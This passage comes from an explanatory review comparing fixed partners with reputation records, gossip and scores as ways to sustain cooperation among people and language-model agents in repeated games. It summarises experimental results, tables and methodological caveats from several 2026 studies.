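It is less clear that people excuse justified refusals when deciding whom to help. Molleman and colleagues think it plausible that donors would forgive a person's refusal more easily if they had first refused that person themselves. But they cite possible evidence against this from a 2001 experiment by Milinski and co-authors, which tested whether people follow image scoring or the standing rule.

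Nesterov's reviews also suggest that higher-order information may increase cooperation. Reviews led to more cooperation than star ratings did, and a review can explain that a partner defected in retaliation, which a star rating can't. But people may also have responded to praise, criticism or appeals to cooperate in the reviews. To isolate the effect of higher-order information, an experiment would have to give one group a list of each person's actions and another group the same list with the standing of each action's recipient.

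## What do language-model agents do under each?

A language model can play any game that a researcher describes to it in words, so researchers can test the same players under both mechanisms without programming a separate strategy for each mechanism. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models this way and found that they cooperated much more with fixed partners than with strangers whose records they could see.

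### The same models with fixed and changing partners

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The instructions told each model to maximize its own total points. They labelled the actions with neutral codes and didn't name the games, of which there were four:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs 1 point and gives the other player 2.
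- In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it in a pool, which grows by half before they split it equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds.

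Players with fixed partners saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds, while players with changing partners saw their new partner's last three games. A short record listed each player's moves in those games, so it included slightly more than a first-order record, which leaves out the opponents' moves. A nested record also included those opponents' own earlier games, making it a higher-order record.

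The continuation probability δ was 0.8, so players could expect four more rounds on average, either with the same partner or with others. Every run lasted 15 rounds, but the researchers gave later rounds less weight because a game that ended at random would be less likely to reach them.

They put all payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the score equals the share of cooperative choices. In the trust game, it depends only on how often the first player invests, because sharing the proceeds just moves points from one player to the other. The table rescales the payoffs for each game in the same way as the averages:

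| | No mechanism | Fixed partners | Changing partners, short records | Changing partners, nested records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Theory doesn't predict this gap. If players punish a defection forever, the δ needed for cooperation ranges from 0.25 in the traveller's dilemma to 0.625 in the trust game, so a δ of 0.8 is enough in all four games. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium with either fixed partners or nested records if δ is high enough. For nested records, the proof uses the standing rule and requires complete histories. When histories are cut off after a few rounds, as in the experiment, they prove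 only that a cooperative Nash equilibrium exists under both mechanisms. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under both, so the gap reflects which equilibrium, if any, the models reached.

In Bolton and colleagues' markets with student participants, fixed partners also did better than strangers with track records. Tewolde and colleagues instead contrast their result with an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues that didn't clearly favour either direct or indirect reciprocity.

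### Why records helped less

Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read the players' written reasoning and sort it into 15 kinds of justification. Under both mechanisms, players often mentioned trust or influencing others' later choices. With changing partners, players also mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions in 58% of decisions, far more than under any other mechanism. Players occasionally gave reciprocity as a reason when their partners were fixed, but not when their partners changed.

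When partners changed, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against someone who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with someone who had just cooperated than with someone who had no record yet, so a good record brought little reward. The student buyers likewise trusted sellers with no record more than sellers who had shipped their last order. In both experiments, players without a record appear mostly at the start, so the difference may partly reflect trust declining over time.

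Many models also defected in the first round. With changing partners, all except the two Gemini versions did so at least half the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often did so with fixed partners as well. With changing partners, though, a player's next partner sees the early defection and usually responds by defecting, which then goes on that partner's record too.

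Agents that cooperate in such a group can earn less than they would if everyone defected. With nested records, the reasoning version of Gemini averaged 0.95 points per round in the public goods game, while universal defection would have earned it 1 point. The two Gemini versions had the highest average scores with fixed partners and the lowest with changing ones.

### Longer histories and longer games

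In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ and the number of past rounds that players could see. Their payoffs correspond to these rates of cooperation:

| Rounds visible | δ | Fixed partners | Short records | Nested records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 86% | 54% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 84% | 32% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 85% | 49% | 54% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 85% | 42% | 41% |

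They conclude that agents cooperated less under reputation when histories were longer or δ was higher. Long histories may be hard for the models to use. The effect of δ is stranger, since a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable.

The scoring may explain part of the trend. At δ = 0.7, the first round counts for about 30% of the score, but at δ = 0.9 it counts for only 10% to 13%. If players cooperate most in the first round, a lower δ raises the score even if nobody behaves differently. The trend is also irregular, since cooperation with nested records was lowest at the middle value of δ.

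Fixed partners did best in all five settings, by a wide margin. The ranking of the two kinds of record is less certain, because nested records did better in two of the five.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users switched to whichever models earned more. All six models started with equal shares of the population, and the shares of the better-earning ones grew over 1,000 steps. The average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with fixed partners, but fell from 0.07 to 0.02 without any mechanism. The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation because it requires knowing what each model earns against each of the others, and with changing partners all the models played in one mixed group. The 0.99 therefore can't be compared with the 0.32 and 0.23. Selection might have raised those scores too, or lowered them if too few models rewarded good records.

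Each combination had only three runs, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any single pairing. The records appeared in only one format, as lists of coded actions and points. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

### Gossip instead of lists

Models can make much better use of reputations when the information comes in another form. In the donation game in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, no two players met more than once, so tit-for-tat was impossible. Only the donor and recipient saw what the donor did, but the recipient could post a public message about it in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

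Without these messages, six of the eight models never helped anyone, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time and GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time. With them, the models helped between 60% and 100% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning went from never helping to always helping.

When players could send only a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the instructions explained which digit meant good. Even with that explanation, several models cooperated less than with full messages. A written message can state both what happened and how the writer judges it, so it helps players agree on a norm as well as on the facts.

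Raising the discount factor generally increased cooperation, especially among reasoning models. This matches theory but is the opposite of what Tewolde and colleagues found. The reasoning models also mostly refused to help when they knew which round would be the last, even with gossip. Some ordinary chat models kept helping anyway, so their cooperation is weaker evidence that a mechanism gives players the right incentives.

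The messages could be false. In one test, two players always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the honest players still earned more than these two, because they checked the gossip against their own experience and stopped helping them.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* has no version with fixed partners, so it can't compare gossip with tit-for-tat. Its games and models also differ from those of Tewolde and colleagues, so the higher cooperation rates may not be due to the messages alone.

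### Do the models respond to partners or to scores?

A group's level of cooperation depends on how all its members behave. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) isolated individual responses by having five small open models play against scripted opponents. Three of the five models were reasoning models, and the other two were ordinary models trained to follow instructions.

In the test of direct reciprocity, each model played 30 rounds against either a generous opponent or an extortionate one, which cooperates just enough to keep the other player cooperating while taking most of the gains. The reasoning models cooperated 29 percentage points more often with the generous opponent. The ordinary models cooperated almost equally with both, and one of them, Llama, became more cooperative after an opponent exploited it.

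In the test of indirect reciprocity, the models played a single round with a stranger who had a public score between −5 and 5. Reasoning models cooperated with high-scoring strangers more often than with low-scoring ones, by 53 percentage points, and ordinary models did so by 37. The ordinary models could use a reputation score even though they barely reacted to how a partner treated them. A score may be easier to use because it already sums up a player's behaviour, so the model doesn't have to work out the player's strategy from a series of moves.

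These results are consistent with the advantage of fixed partners, because reacting to a score that a researcher has made up is easier than building and maintaining accurate reputations in a group. Jung and colleagues also found that some failures of direct reciprocity came from short-sightedness. When they reminded one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total, the gap between how often it cooperated with generous opponents and with extortionate ones grew from 53 to 80 points.

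Some small models hardly react to whether they will meet the same partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five of them with people in an earlier experiment without reputation records. People cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% with changing ones. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%). Each figure for a model comes from a single run of 100 rounds.

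Larger comparisons also suggest that such results may not apply to people. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), each of twelve models playing the prisoner's dilemma either cooperated far more often than the human range of 20% to 50% or never cooperated.

### Adding a score to agents that remember their partners

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated adding ratings to a market where traders already remember one another. The market had 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods, needed the other two and could trade with seven to nine neighbours. In any trade, an agent could take the other's goods without delivering its own. Agents saw a summary of their past dealings with each partner and could post public warnings. From round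 51 onwards, the researchers added a total of 16 agents that always cheated.

Over 200 rounds, honest agents earned an average of 1,209 points without a public score and 1,105 with one. The agents with a public score were behind even before the cheats arrived, with 283 points to 318. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

Their score was also slow to expose cheats. It started at 1, and each trade changed it to

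0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for an honest trade and 0 for cheating. Someone who cheats five times in a row from the start still has a score of 0.59. Traders who remember a partner's last move would have reacted after the first time.

In another condition, agents could see the scores and also cut links to some neighbours and request links to others. Honest agents then earned 1,352 points, 12% more than without either feature. Ng and Shen cite a similar system, RepuNet, in which cooperation in public goods games rose from 19% to 85%. As in the human experiments where players chose their partners, these results don't separate the effect of the records from the effect of being able to leave. RepuNet also started with an advantage because, according to *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, its initial population included some altruistic agents.
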